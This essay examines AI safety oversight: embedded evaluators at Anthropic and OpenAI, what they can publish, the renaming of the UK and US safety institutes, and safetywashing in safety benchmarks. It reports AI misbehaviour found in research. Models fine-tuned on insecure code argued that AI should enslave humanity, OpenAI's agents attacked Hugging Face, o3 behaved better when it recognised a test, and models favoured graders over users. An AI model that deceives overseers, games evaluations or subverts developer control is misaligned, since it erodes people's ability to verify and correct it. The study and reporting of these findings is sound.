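These are good reasons to study the newest models, but to justify building them, developers who fear AI also need to argue that someone will build them anyway. Amodei writes that abstaining could leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He hopes that a careful company can succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

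The objection is that this reasoning justifies the race its proponents warn about. A company that wants to study the next generation of models has to train one. To get the billions of dollars this costs from investors and customers, it needs models at least as good as its rivals'. The rivals then speed up, and each can say that its safety team needs a newer model. Amodei called for slower progress in September, so he evidently thinks today's models are capable enough to be worth studying for a while, but for the previous five years the same reasoning had always supported building the next one.

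Only some safety research needs privileged access. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples of insecure code to further train GPT-4o and several models whose weights anyone can download. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humanity. None of the researchers worked for a leading developer, and they retrained GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sold to the public.

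Outsiders could not have used that method to learn how OpenAI's agents behave inside OpenAI. To answer such questions, they need access to the company but don't need to own the model, just as a food inspector has to enter a factory but doesn't have to run one. The claim that developers are indispensable is much stronger as a description of who holds the evidence now than as an argument about who should hold it.

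### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outsiders deeper access. METR was the first to start, at Anthropic in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had desks and company equipment at Anthropic, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

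OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Each organisation has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it studies | What it may publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Its findings, without a company veto | Sensitive information in agreed categories; Anthropic decides what falls into them |
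| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' control | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
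| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

METR takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large numbers of free tokens for using their models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI will provide computing power, devices and a workspace but no payment. It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research or Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work, but also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it does not badly need OpenAI's money.

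No law requires either company to keep evaluators in its offices, so both can end the arrangement if they are willing to break a public promise and perhaps a contract. OpenAI can end it without breaking either, because the pilots are short. Transluce's lasts six weeks from early December, and Apollo Research's six-person team has four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, and OpenAI may read Transluce's first report before they do.

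In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

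The ban on Transluce publishing results from internal models is a more serious limit, because it covers the period before release, when Apollo Research expects some of the worst dangers to appear. If Transluce discovered that an unreleased model was deceiving its overseers, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but the public would not. Transluce can at least report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

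### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows what evaluators can learn with such access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, from August to October, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

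The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said publicly in August that its research had accelerated significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could see how close the estimate was to two.

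METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable both for a company worried about a race and for one protecting its lead. METR was free to describe the important redactions and share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

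### Is METR like Enron's auditor?

Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for audits in 2000 and slightly more for other services, so a partner who refused to sign the accounts would have risked about $52 million a year. Karpf expects embedded evaluation of AI to fail because of salaries as well. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which might slow such moves but will not remove the difference in pay.

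In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. Gyges also suspects that a $10 million grant to METR from a RAND Corporation programme really came from Coefficient Giving, whose former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient funded the programme, but Gyges admits being unable to prove that the money was meant for METR.

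The financial part of the comparison with Andersen is weak. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It lists foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors, and also lists a small contract from the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and losing Anthropic's goodwill would not bankrupt it. But METR can get access to unreleased models only from the companies that develop them, so it depends on those companies for evidence rather than income.

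METR has acknowledged that this dependence affects its reporting. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the report, but until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could drop out without the public being told. If the company with the most alarming results had left, readers would have seen a more reassuring report about the other three. All four stayed, but METR writes that it offered this option partly to preserve its working relationships. For the same reason, it was slow to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

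In May, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026), which it probably would not have done if it had become subservient to the company. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR deeper access three months later, so at least this criticism did not end METR's role as an evaluator. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

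METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it or delay a release, and in the past it has said that it does not audit anyone or provide meaningful oversight. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature. Accountants check a company's books against rules that their profession agreed on long ago, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She wants the evidence to be public so that people can judge it for themselves. On that view, Anthropic's redactions matter more than METR's friendships, because an expert's verdict is worth less when experts have no agreed standard.

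Anthropic has said it will propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The European AI Office can already demand to examine general-purpose models, so it is one of the few evaluators that developers cannot refuse.

### How two governments dropped "safety"

Public institutes do not need developers' money either, but Britain's and America's have relied on developers' consent to test their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given Britain's institute anything close to pre-release access. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had used voluntary agreements to jointly test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

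Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study everything from bias and misinformation to what it called the most unlikely but extreme risk, humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute planned to test models for abilities useful to criminals and weapon makers, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of control. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would now focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech, but Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said its work would not change.

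The American AI Safety Institute opened at about the same time as the British one, inside a standards agency of the Commerce Department. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that a new agreement for the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to test for demonstrable risks, look for hidden dangers in foreign models, and resist what the administration considered burdensome regulation abroad.

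| Subject | British institute after February 2025 | American centre after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept, though not prominent in the announcement | Not among the announced priorities |
| Bias and fairness | Dropped as a focus | Dropped, except for "ideological bias" |
| Rival countries' models | Not a stated priority | Added |

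Fear of extinction does not seem to have driven these changes, since it should have moved loss of control to the top of both lists, and Washington's list left it out. A White House plan the following month did, however, ask the centre to help with a military research programme on controlling AI systems. National security explains much better why both governments kept weapons and hacking, and party politics explains why the Trump administration rejected work on fairness. Britain may have wanted to please that administration, since the renaming came three days after Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

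The extinction framing explains more about what the British institute kept than about what it dropped. The institute has kept funding research on alignment and on controlling models that might be hostile, which an ordinary security agency would probably not have started in 2023. It has also studied political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, so it did not abandon every social question. But critics can fairly say that the institute was already used to ranking dangers by severity, which made it easy to justify dropping bias. Ministers said the new focus was on the most serious risks, and people who fear extinction had used that argument for years.

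### Safetywashing

Developers also influence safety research by choosing which test results to advertise. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, investigated whether common safety tests measured safety. It defines safetywashing as presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety.

They combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number for general capability. Then they used a rank correlation to check how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general capability. For *n* models, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

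Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in general capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A company could raise its score on that test just by training a bigger model. If the safety ranks were 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 instead, the squared differences would add up to 26 and the correlation would be −0.3. To do well on that test, a company would have to do something besides making its model more capable.

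Many of the real tests resembled the first example. Scores on popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge closely tracked general capability, while scores on tests of bias did so much less. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. When a safety score closely tracks capability, the company would have got the improvement anyway and deserves little credit for safety work. The improvement is still real, since a model that knows more repeats fewer myths. Safety and capability gains are hard to separate in practice, and Delaney and colleagues likewise found no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research.

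The models in that study are now obsolete, but later work supported its main point. In 2025 Ren and other colleagues published MASK, a test that separates honesty from knowledge by first establishing what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many models that scored well on older truthfulness tests lied under pressure.

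A different problem has since become more important, which is that a good score might come from a model that is safe or from one that has learned what examiners like. Cotra has this doubt about the alignment scores that companies publish. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had cut covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of their tests. But the training also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it recognised a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI have also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what users ask for. Transluce's staff will be able to read some OpenAI models' raw reasoning, which may reveal when a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, but they can publish what they find only for models that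 OpenAI has already released.
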